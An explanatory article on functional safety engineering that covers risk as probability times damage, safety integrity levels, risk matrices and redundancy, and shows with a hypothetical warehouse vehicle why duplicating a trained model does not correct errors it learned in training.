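# Risk as probability times damage, and why redundancy does not correct what a system has learned wrongly

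## What do safety engineers mean by a fault, a failure and redundancy?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly, at the right moment, to keep people from getting hurt. Examples include emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants, railway signals, and switches that stop a machine when someone opens its cover. Engineers judge a design by its risk, which combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. They commonly reduce risk through redundancy, which means fitting a second device that can do the job if the first one fails. Redundancy works well against parts that wear out. Judging whether it also works against wrong behaviour that a machine has learned, and that a copy of the machine shares, requires a few terms that engineers use more strictly than other people do.

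Most of these terms come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and computer-based safety equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and several industries have based their own standards on it. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The guide gives the example of a thermal sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats. This is functional safety because the equipment has to detect the heat and act on it. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. IEC treats functional safety as one method among several and gives primary importance to removing or reducing dangers through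 the design itself. The standard does not cover sabotage or other unauthorised interference.

### Hazard, harm, safety function, demand, channel

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the standard's vocabulary, counts damage to property or the environment only if people's health suffers as a result, whereas the chapter *Definitions and Terminology* counts such damage even if no one's health suffers. Both definitions include injuries caused by machines. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and severity is how bad that harm would be.

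The 2004 guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The blade is the hazard, and the harm could be a bruise or the loss of a hand. A switch on the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. IEC requires the blade to stop within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. Stopping the blade is a safety function, a function that must act to keep a hazard from causing harm. It includes everything between the event and the result, here the switch, the wiring, the motor and the brake, so it fails if the brake is worn out, even if the switch works perfectly.

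Engineers analyse the hazards to determine what a safety function must do, and assess the risk to determine how reliably it must do it. They call the second requirement safety integrity. IEC 61508 grades it in four levels, with level 4 the most demanding.

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. For the blade, that means each time someone lifts the cover while the blade is turning. Some systems face demands daily and others may go years without one, and the standard uses a different measure for each kind. In its 1997 draft, the IEC sets the border between them at one demand a year, with a further condition about how often engineers test the system. Below the border, the measure is the probability that the function fails when a demand comes; above it, the measure is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

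A channel is one complete path from sensor to decision that can perform the safety function alone. The standard is looser and allows engineers to speak of two channels when two computers share a single sensor. On a drawing, such a system looks more redundant than it is, because both computers lose their input if the sensor fails.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, arranges faults, errors and failures in a chain of cause and effect. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's behaviour, as its users experience it, departs from correct service.

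Suppose dirt jams the switch on the blade's cover in the "closed" position. The jam is a fault, but it is dormant while the cover is shut because "closed" is the correct value. When an operator lifts the cover, the control unit still holds the value "closed", which is now an error. If the blade is turning and does not stop within the required second, the safety function has failed. If the blade is at rest, the error ends when the cover is closed again, without causing a failure, and perhaps nobody finds the jammed switch that day.

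The chain from fault to failure repeats at every scale. A switch maker counts a jammed switch as a failure, because it no longer does what it should, while the builder of the machine counts it as a fault in one component.

Engineers also distinguish between dangerous and safe failures. A failure is dangerous if the blade keeps turning when the cover is open, and safe if the blade stops while the cover is shut, which interrupts work but hurts nobody. Much of the design of redundant systems consists of accepting more failures of one kind to get fewer of the other.

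### Random and systematic faults

A random fault is a hardware fault that arises at an unpredictable time through wear or physical disturbance. Examples include a corroded contact, a cracked solder joint, and a value in memory altered by a burst of radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular switch will fail, but across a large number of switches, failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in calculations. If a part has worn out, replacing it with an identical new one removes the fault.

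A systematic fault is a fault built in by specification, design, data or training, which causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. If the blade's specification mistakenly gave 50 mm instead of 5 mm, every machine in the series would let an operator reach under the cover while the blade was still turning, whether the machine was new or ten years old. Fitting a new switch of the same type would not help, because the old one worked as designed. According to the IEC, only a modification of the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate the cause. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, distinguishes systematic failures from random ones on the grounds that a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 under the right conditions.

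Systematic failures can look irregular, because the conditions that trigger them may be rare and occur haphazardly. Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that seldom occur and are very difficult to reproduce. A technician on site can find it hard to tell such a fault from a loose wire. But unlike with a loose wire, if someone recreates the conditions exactly, the failure will recur in that unit and in every other unit of the same design.

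According to IEC, engineers can predict the rate of failures from random hardware faults with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate from systematic faults, because the events that lead to those are so hard to foresee. A failure rate on a data sheet may therefore cover only random hardware faults.

That part need not be the larger one. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, reports that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures and that complex systems later forced them to pay far more attention to systematic ones. The overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, which mainly classified each incident by the stage of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. Specification accounted for 44%, design and implementation for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. So the primary causes of more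 than 60% of the incidents were present before the system entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery rather than from industry at large, so the exact shares should not carry much weight.

### Redundancy and its three common arrangements

Redundancy means having more than is needed to perform a function, such as two channels where one would do. The redundancy is identical if the channels are copies of each other, and diverse if they perform the same safety function using different designs, data, sensors or principles. Both kinds need a rule for combining the channels' answers into one action, and three arrangements are common.

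In the first, either of two channels can trigger the safe action. The blade's cover gets two switches, each wired to cut the power on its own, so the blade keeps turning only if both fail to respond. Engineers write this as "1oo2", for one out of two. The drawback is that two switches, instead of one, can now stop the machine needlessly.

Where needless stops are expensive, as in a plant that takes a day to restart, designers often prefer three channels and have the system shut down when any two of them signal danger ("two out of three", or 2oo3). A single faulty channel then cannot prevent a necessary shut-down or cause a needless one.

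The remaining arrangement compares two channels and stops the machine when they disagree, so the system does not have to determine which channel was right. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-stop" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and a compared pair aims at that behaviour. This assumes that halting is safe, which is true for a blade but not for an aircraft in flight, because it must be kept under control. When the channels can only output "stop" or "carry on", a compared pair reacts just as a one-out-of-two pair does, since a single "stop" is enough to halt the machine. The two arrangements differ when the channels output a speed or a steering angle, for example, because neither channel's value is then safe in itself.

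None of these arrangements helps when all the channels are wrong in the same way. Engineers call the failure of several channels from one shared cause a common cause failure. The cause may be physical. *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), from the engineering company ABB, gives the example of three flow sensors under a two-out-of-three vote that all fail because the area around them gets too hot. The cause may also be in the design. *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency statement on the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, lists the simultaneous failure of both inertial reference systems, which supply a rocket's position and attitude. One was the backup for the other, and the two had identical hardware and software.

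### A trained model, and a vehicle that depends on one

In the systems described so far, a person wrote down the rules the equipment follows, with values such as 5 mm and one second. A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends instead on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. To obtain a model that detects people, developers collect many images and label each one according to whether it shows a person. The procedure runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly so that the output would have been closer to correct, repeating this many times. Developers then test the model. If they are satisfied, they usually freeze the weights, so the model does not change with use, and copy the same weights to every unit they sell. People who work with such models use the word "error" for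 any wrong output, which is looser than safety engineers' usage. A learned error is wrong behaviour that a model acquired in training and repeats on the same kind of input, so it is a systematic fault.

A hypothetical driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse illustrates all of these terms. A camera at the front films the floor ahead, a trained model on the vehicle's computer judges whether a person is in the path, and if so the computer applies the brakes. The hazard is the moving vehicle, and the harm is injury to someone it hits. The safety function is to stop before reaching a person in the path. Standing still is safe, so the designer can use any of the three arrangements. The camera, computer and model together make up one channel. A camera that stops working because of age has a random fault, which an identical new camera removes. If the model does not recognise people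 who are crouching, it has a learned error, which remains after a technician replaces the camera and computer and loads the same weights.

As a second channel, the designer could add another camera and computer running the same model, which would be identical redundancy, or a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any obstacle, which would be diverse redundancy.

In this example, people get into the vehicle's path 100 times a year, and each time counts as one demand. A miss is a demand on which the vehicle fails to stop, and we assume that every miss causes exactly one serious injury. In real warehouses some misses do less harm, because people jump aside and slow vehicles sometimes only bruise them. The assumption keeps severity constant, so the number of injuries in a year equals the number of misses. By the standard's threshold, 100 demands a year would call for a failure rate per hour,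 but a count of misses per demand is easier to follow.

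## How is risk calculated from probability and damage, and when does the product mislead?

Most safety standards take their definition of risk from Guide 51, which IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for people who draft standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as a "combination" of how probable harm is and how severe it would be, but does not specify how to combine the two. Engineers often multiply them, because the product is the average harm to expect in a year. But an average leaves out a good deal, including whether a thousand machines fail one at a time or together.

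### The product as expected loss

Suppose that a certain accident happens p times a year on average and does damage d each time. Over a long period of T years it happens about p × T times and does p × T × d of damage in total. Dividing by T gives p × d a year. If several different accidents are possible, their damages add up:

R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

R is the expected loss, and each possible accident in the sum is called a scenario. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses this sum as its main definition. The unit of R is damage per unit of time, such as euros or injuries a year.

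Suppose that the warehouse vehicle fails to stop on 11 demands in 10,000, a miss probability of 0.0011. Then

100 demands a year × 0.0011 misses per demand × 1 serious injury per miss = 0.11 serious injuries a year,

or about one every nine years. If the vehicle also dropped a load once in 50 years and seriously injured two people each time, that scenario would add 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.15. Broken goods cannot go into the same sum unless somebody puts a price on an injury.

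The figure of 0.11 is a frequency, the average number of serious injuries per year. The probability of at least one serious injury in a year is slightly lower, 1 − 0.9989¹⁰⁰ or about 0.104, because some years would have more than one. The difference hardly matters for rare events, but it matters for common ones. With no safety function, the vehicle would injure 100 people a year on our assumptions, and that figure cannot be a probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

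ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into three parts: how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. For the vehicle, the exposure is 100 demands a year and the hazardous event is a miss. If half the people jumped clear, the risk would fall to 0.055 injuries a year, even though the model had not improved.

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin explains why engineers often assign a single severity to a hazard, as the example does. They want the expected loss, but they often cannot work out how likely each degree of harm is, so they use the worst case as a cautious estimate. Many calculated "products" are therefore a probability times a worst case, and they overstate the expected loss.

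### From a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

A designer can't tell from a figure of 0.11 injuries a year whether to improve the vehicle until someone decides how much risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and safety as freedom from any risk above that level. Cost and technical feasibility also affect what is tolerable, and their guide advises drafters to review the level when new technology makes improvements affordable.

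Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to setting such a level in isolation. They argue that a rational person accepts a risk only in return for some benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap measure would reduce it. The guide's list of considerations partly answers this objection, but a calculation still needs a number, and choosing it is a judgement about people's values.

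Suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too far once every five years, that each such event would kill one operator if nothing intervened, and that the company tolerates one death in 10,000 years from this cause. The risk without protection is 0.2 deaths a year, and the target is 0.0001. Dividing the first by the second shows that a shut-down function must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on at most one demand in 2,000.

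IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the bands for functions that rarely face demands, each of which spans a factor of ten. Functions that face frequent demands have separate bands, measured in dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* shows the two scales side by side.

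| Safety integrity level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Rare demands: risk reduction factor | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor needs a level 3 function. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) explains to senior managers that level 3 means the actual risk without that one function is more than 1,000 times the tolerable risk. It also raises the question of whether any company would want to admit to a risk that calls for level 4. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers functions that reduce risk by a factor of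 ten or less, which fall below level 1.

The vehicle belongs in the last column because it faces 100 demands a year. If it runs around the clock, 0.11 misses a year is about 13 per million hours, which is not quite good enough for level 1. Someone who looked up 0.0011 in the column for rare demands would assign it level 2. The two scales agree at one demand a year, since a year has nearly 10,000 hours, and the gap between them grows by one level with every tenfold increase in demands. A safety integrity level therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the function has to act.

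Suppose the warehouse's owner tolerates 0.02 serious injuries a year, or one every 50 years. The miss probability then has to fall from 0.0011 to 0.0002. A designer might hope to achieve this by adding a second channel, which would leave the severity unchanged. Whether a second channel would be enough depends on why the vehicle misses people, which can't be determined from the product of probability and severity.

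### Standards and laws that sort risks into classes

Carmakers start from the same definition of risk but do not multiply probability by damage. The definition in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, matches Guide 51 word for word, as quoted in the CCAM Taxonomy's *Risk* (2025), a glossary for automated driving. But O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains that engineers who apply the standard never calculate a risk value. They estimate severity and probability separately, then combine them with controllability, which is how easily the driver or others can avert the harm, to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D.

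Severity, exposure and controllability are each estimated as a class. Severity runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that fill more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. The highest class on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one letter, and below ASIL A ordinary quality management is enough.

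Steering that locks at motorway speed would be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the same fault were dangerous only while the car was pulling a trailer, and trailers accounted for less than 1% of driving time, the exposure rating would drop to E2 and the result would be ASIL B.

This amounts to adding up class numbers. Adding them would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities if each class stood for ten times as much as the one below, because the class numbers would then work like logarithms. Exposure and controllability come close to that, with boundaries at 1% and 10%. Severity does not, because the standard does not define how many broken legs equal one death. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into three parts, and exposure and controllability correspond to two of them. The third is the chance that the system fails. Engineers leave it out because the ASIL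 determines how much effort they must put into preventing that failure.

The European Commission's railway regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), uses frequency instead of probability and defines risk as the frequency of accidents and incidents that result in harm, together with the severity of that harm. Amendments from 2015 distinguish a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, from a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many and kills several. They also define two limits on how often a failure may occur, at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour ("improbable") and at most 10⁻⁹ ("highly improbable"), with the stricter limit for failures that can lead directly to a catastrophic accident. To keep the product of frequency and deaths constant, an accident with ten deaths would only have to be ten times rarer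 than an accident with one. The hundredfold step between the limits is stricter than that for any accident with fewer than a hundred deaths.

The EU's AI Act takes its definition of risk almost unchanged from Guide 51. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it is. The same article counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights among the "serious incidents" an AI system can cause, alongside deaths and damage to property. These harms have no common unit, so it is hard to imagine a single product of probability and damage for the whole Act. In practice, the Act sorts systems into levels. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters and computer games as examples of the many applications that face few rules or none.

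ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for risk management, departs furthest from probability times damage. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which mentions neither probability nor harm and includes welcome effects. This definition suits a company deciding whether to enter a new market, but is little help to an engineer who has to state how often a vehicle may hit someone.

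### Equal products can stand for very different harms

The vehicle causes 0.11 serious injuries a year. A hypothetical gas tank next door that leaks once in 1,000 years and seriously injures 110 people when it does would have the same product, 0.11 injuries a year. But the vehicle would send one person to hospital about every nine years. The tank would most likely never leak in anyone's lifetime, though a leak would overwhelm the local hospital.

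Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason, and prefer "probability and consequence". For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. They add up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario downwards to get a curve that shows how likely the damage is to be at least a given amount. The expected loss is only the mean of this curve.

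When the damage is a number of deaths, engineers call this an FN curve, with the number of deaths N along the bottom and the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths up the side. According to TU Delft, nuclear engineers introduced such curves in the 1960s, and many industries now use them to compare and limit risks. A similar curve for serious injuries shows how our two examples differ. The vehicle's curve starts at 0.11 a year for one or more injuries and drops to zero at two, because no miss injures more than one person. The tank's curve stays at 0.001 a year up to 110 injuries.

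The mean is still useful alongside the curve. Expected losses can be added across scenarios and sites, and a manager can compare them with the price of a safety measure. A company that operates hundreds of unrelated warehouses will probably see losses close to the average every year, so the average is what matters for its budget. Curves are also harder to rank. The vehicle's curve is higher at one injury and the tank's is higher from two upwards, and Kaplan and Garrick concede that nobody can readily say which risk is greater in such cases. They show how to reduce a curve to a single number by giving large damages extra weight, but warn that this loses much of the information. Someone who fears large accidents more than small ones then has to choose the weights, and other people may reasonably choose different ones.

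### Risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of curves or precise products. This is a table with classes of frequency along one side and classes of severity along the other. The colour of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows how urgently someone should act. Matrices are so widespread that, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people use them without question.

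In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematical properties of risk matrices and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Users may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories themselves.

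A border between two classes can be enough to rank two events in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls an event "rare" if it happens less than 0.1 times a year and "occasional" if it happens 0.1 to 1 times a year, and calls damage "serious" if it is €10,000 to €100,000. One event happens 0.09 times a year and costs €90,000 each time, an expected loss of €8,100 a year. Another happens 0.11 times a year and costs €11,000, an expected loss of €1,210 a year. Both are serious, but only the second is occasional, so it gets the higher rating although its expected loss is less than a sixth of the first's. Within the cell for occasional and serious events, expected losses range from €1,000 to €100,000 a year, but all get the same colour.

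Cox's harshest criticism of risk matrices is that they can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse accidents are rarer. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk as low if both values fall in the lower half, and as medium if only one does. Suppose also that probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk on the list. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is then rated low, although its product of 0.14 is larger than the 0.09 of a medium risk with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15. Every low risk on this list has a product of at least 0.125, and every medium risk has a smaller one. The matrix therefore puts every pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

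How much this matters depends on which risks people put into matrices. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, points out that his general argument about ranking errors assumes independent and evenly spread probabilities and impacts, which real lists of hazards are unlikely to have. Cox, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, writes that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. That seems right for safety, since minor injuries at work far outnumber deaths.

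Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop and to present complicated data, while accepting that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. But some errors come from the organisations that design the matrices. A review in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT found that most of the papers it examined had coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. More careful colouring would fix the inconsistency but not the loss of detail inside a cell.

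Another response is to keep the matrix and improve its inputs. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for public warnings in which forecasters start from probabilities for each level of severity, and others can later evaluate the warnings objectively. This works where forecasters have such probabilities, as they do for the weather.

### Nobody may know the probability

The builder of a new machine may not have any data on how often it fails. Nobody has watched the vehicle's model make millions of decisions in real warehouses, so a figure such as 0.0011 can look measured when it is a guess.

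Kaplan and Garrick reply by separating two meanings of "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as how often the vehicle would miss someone in a million demands. They reserve "probability" for how confident somebody is. They argue that when data are scarce, probability is all an analyst has. The analyst should therefore state how confident they are in each possible miss frequency, rather than claim to know the true one. This turns the single risk curve into a family of curves.

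Analysts can do this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose that before any test an analyst considers every miss frequency from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and that the vehicle then stops correctly in all 1,000 test demands. The theorem gives an average estimate of 1/1,002, or about 0.001, and a 5% chance that the true frequency is above 0.003. With 100 demands a year, the analyst would report an expected 0.1 serious injuries a year and a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3, which is much more informative than reporting 0.1 alone.

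The answer depends partly on the starting assumption, so an analyst who trusted the system more beforehand would get a lower figure from the same test. Kaplan and Garrick maintain that two rational people with identical information must assign the same probabilities. That may be so, but a manufacturer and a regulator seldom have identical information. The calculation also assumes that the demands in the test resemble those in real use. If nobody crouched during the 1,000 tests, the result can't be applied to people who crouch. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said that reaching inside carried no risk.

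Analysts cover unforeseen dangers by adding a scenario called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency from the absence of such events so far. This is better than leaving them out. It works best for industries that have run similar plants for decades, and provides little assurance about a machine in its first year.

Regulators tend to accept an estimate if its weaknesses are stated openly. The UK Office for Product Safety & Standards' *Risk Lexicon* (2021) calls for expert judgement where data are lacking, with reasons for the estimate and a statement of how uncertain it is. Ladkin sees a firmer limit on estimation where someone attacks a system on purpose. Whether a person with the skill to exploit a weakness wants to do so today depends on that person's life and mood, which engineers cannot estimate, so he proposes grading security risks by what an attacker could do. The vehicle's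 misses come from people walking around a warehouse, so it still makes sense to speak of the frequency of misses, even if nobody has measured it well.

### One model in a thousand machines

The mean is most misleading when many machines run the same model. If each of 1,000 machines fails on a given day with a probability of 0.001, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day. This is true whether or not the machines fail independently, because the expected total is always the sum of the individual expected values.

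If each machine fails for its own reasons, such as a worn cable, the chance of a day without failures is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and most other days have one or two. If instead all the failures come from a single fault that every machine shares, and its trigger reaches the whole fleet at once, no machine fails on 99.9% of days and all 1,000 fail together on the remaining 0.1%.

| Machines that fail on the same day | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if all share one fault |
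|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| at least 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| at least 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| all 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The columns of the table are two of Kaplan and Garrick's curves. They have the same mean but different spreads. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results differ from the average, is about 1 machine in the independent case and about 32 in the shared one. A repair team of five could cope with almost any day in the first fleet, but in the second it would have nothing to do for years and then face a thousand failures in one day.

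Real fleets lie somewhere in between. If the model cannot recognise crouching people, all the machines share the fault, but people crouch at different times in different warehouses, so the misses are scattered over the year. The misses coincide when all sites share the trigger, for example if a company gave all its staff new winter jackets on the same Monday and the model could not recognise people wearing them. A faulty update of the weights would have the same effect. The EU AI Act addresses harm that spreads widely in its definition of "systemic risk" as one that can propagate "at scale", but it limits the term to the most capable general-purpose models.

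A shared fault also makes the operating record harder to interpret. If machines fail independently at this rate, the operator should expect 365 failures a year, so a year without any is practically impossible. With a shared fault, the chance of such a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. A year without failures therefore rules out independent failures at this rate, but not a shared fault that could make all 1,000 machines fail at once.

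## How much does a second channel help, and why does an identical copy not?

To meet the owner's limit of 0.02 serious injuries a year, the designer of the warehouse vehicle has to cut its misses to less than a fifth. If the designer adds a second channel and lets either channel apply the brakes, the vehicle hits someone only when both miss the same person. The reduction in injuries therefore depends only on how often the second channel misses on the demands where the first has missed.

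### From independent channels to identical ones

If two channels each miss on a demand with probability p, the probability that both miss is p times the probability that the second misses when the first has. If the channels fail independently, a miss by the first does not change the probability that the second misses, so the second factor is also p and the result is p². Two channels that each miss once in 1,000 demands then miss together once in a million. If the second channel misses whenever the first does, the second factor is 1 and the result is p, the same as for one channel.

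Most real pairs lie between these extremes, and the failure correlation ρ measures where. It compares the excess of joint misses over p² with the largest excess possible, which is p − p², or p(1 − p):

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint probability gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use this relation to study cameras and trained models in driverless cars. For rare failures they simplify it to ρp + p². With p = 0.001 the full formula gives these values:

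| Failure correlation ρ | Probability that both miss | How often the second misses when the first has | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.2% | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 1.1% | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | none |

A correlation of 0.01, which people in most fields would treat as zero, removes more than nine tenths of the benefit here, because p² is so small that the term added for correlation outweighs it once ρ exceeds p. Better channels therefore need an even lower correlation. If each channel missed only once in 100,000 demands, adding a second would give a 100,000-fold improvement if the two were independent, but only about 100-fold with a correlation of 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare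 in nature, and they measured values nearer 0.6 between separately trained models.

### Votes among three channels, and shared causes in hardware

Under a two-out-of-three vote, the vehicle fails to stop when at least two of the three channels miss. There are three ways to choose the two that miss, and one way for all three to miss, so for independent channels the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

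For p = 0.001, the probability that three channels voting by majority fail to brake is about 0.000003, three times as high as for two channels when either can brake alone. Designers accept the difference because the vote prevents needless stops. If each channel also had a 0.001 probability of raising a false alarm when the path was clear, the pair would stop needlessly with a probability of about 0.002, and the three voting channels with a probability of only about 0.000003. These figures assume that the channels err independently. Three copies that share an error all miss together, so the probability of a miss is p again.

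Hardware channels do not fail quite independently either, because of common causes such as heat. Part 6 of IEC 61508 covers these with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that disables the other channel too. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, counts as independent. The certification company exida gives a simplified formula for two channels when either can trigger the safe action:

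average probability of failure on demand = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures of one channel, and T is the time between tests that reveal such failures. At time t after a test, the probability that one channel has failed is roughly λt, so the probability that two independent channels have both failed is roughly (λt)². Averaging (λt)² over the interval between tests produces the 3 in the first term. The second term treats the shared causes as a single channel, whose average failure probability is half its value at the end of the interval.

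Suppose each of the two switches on the blade's cover jams at a rate of 0.01 a year, and a technician tests them once a year. One switch alone would fail on 0.005 of demands. Two independent switches would fail on 0.000033, which is 150 times better. If a tenth of each switch's failures come from shared causes (β = 0.1), independent failures contribute 0.000027 and shared causes contribute 0.0005. The pair then fails on about 0.00053 of demands, which is only nine times better than one switch, and shared causes account for about 95% of those failures.

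The full formulas that the 61508 Association reproduces from the standard also distinguish failures that the equipment detects itself from those that only a test reveals, and they include repair time. As in the simpler calculation above, the term for independent failures is three times as large for a two-out-of-three vote as for a pair, while the terms for shared causes are the same in both. Adding a third switch and a vote to the example would raise the result from 0.00053 to 0.00058. Once shared causes dominate, a designer can choose between the two arrangements almost entirely by how many needless stops each causes.

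Engineers can easily misapply the beta factor to a trained model. The rate λ covers only random hardware failures, so β, as a fraction of that rate, excludes errors of design or training. Someone who sets β at 0.1 for the vehicle's two computers has allowed for a shared power supply, but not for the shared weights. Errors caused by the weights would need a separate term, with a β of 1 if both copies receive the same images.

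### The duplicated warehouse vehicle

The vehicle's miss probability of 0.0011 has two causes. The channel misses 0.0001 of demands because of a random hardware fault, and another 0.001 because of a learned error, where the hardware works but the model does not recognise the person.

Suppose the designer adds an identical channel, that hardware faults strike the two independently, and that both models misjudge the same people. The pair then misses whenever the learned error occurs, and otherwise only if both channels have a hardware fault at once:

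0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.00100001

| Arrangement | Misses per demand | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| Identical pair, correctly calculated | 0.00100001 | 0.10 |
| Identical pair, wrongly treated as independent | 0.00000121 | 0.00012 |

The second channel cuts injuries from hardware faults from one in 100 years to one in a million years, as designers expect. But hardware faults caused only a small part of the risk, so the total falls by just 9%, to about five times what the owner tolerates. More copies would not bring it below 0.10 injuries a year.

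The last row comes from squaring the whole 0.0011. This gives an estimate of one injury in more than 8,000 years, but the vehicle would actually injure someone about every ten years, so the estimated risk is roughly 800 times too low. The mistake is easy to make because testing one channel yields a single figure, 0.0011, which does not separate hardware misses from model misses. The failure correlation of this pair is about 0.91.

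If the two causes were reversed, with hardware faults on 0.001 of demands and learned misses on 0.0001, the same duplicate would cut the injuries from 0.11 to about 0.01 a year and satisfy the owner. Duplication therefore becomes less useful as hardware improves. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the mathematics of redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note that design faults cause a growing share of the remaining failures, even in hardware, because physical failures have been successfully reduced.

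If the second channel also missed 0.0011 of people, but not always the same ones, the vehicle would meet the owner's limit only if the correlation between the two channels' failures were about 0.18 or less. At a correlation of 0.6, the vehicle would still cause 0.066 injuries a year, which is fewer than with an identical copy but more than three times the limit.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The two cameras can't occupy the same spot, so the two models receive slightly different images, and one may recognise a person whom the other misses. Slightly different inputs have also helped copies of ordinary programs. Littlewood and colleagues cite Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which a second copy of the software rescued the system from 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures needed a particular combination of conditions in the operating system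 and the other programs, which rarely arose on both machines at once. A frozen model that judges one image at a time keeps no state from earlier images that could differ between copies, so a second copy would probably help it less.

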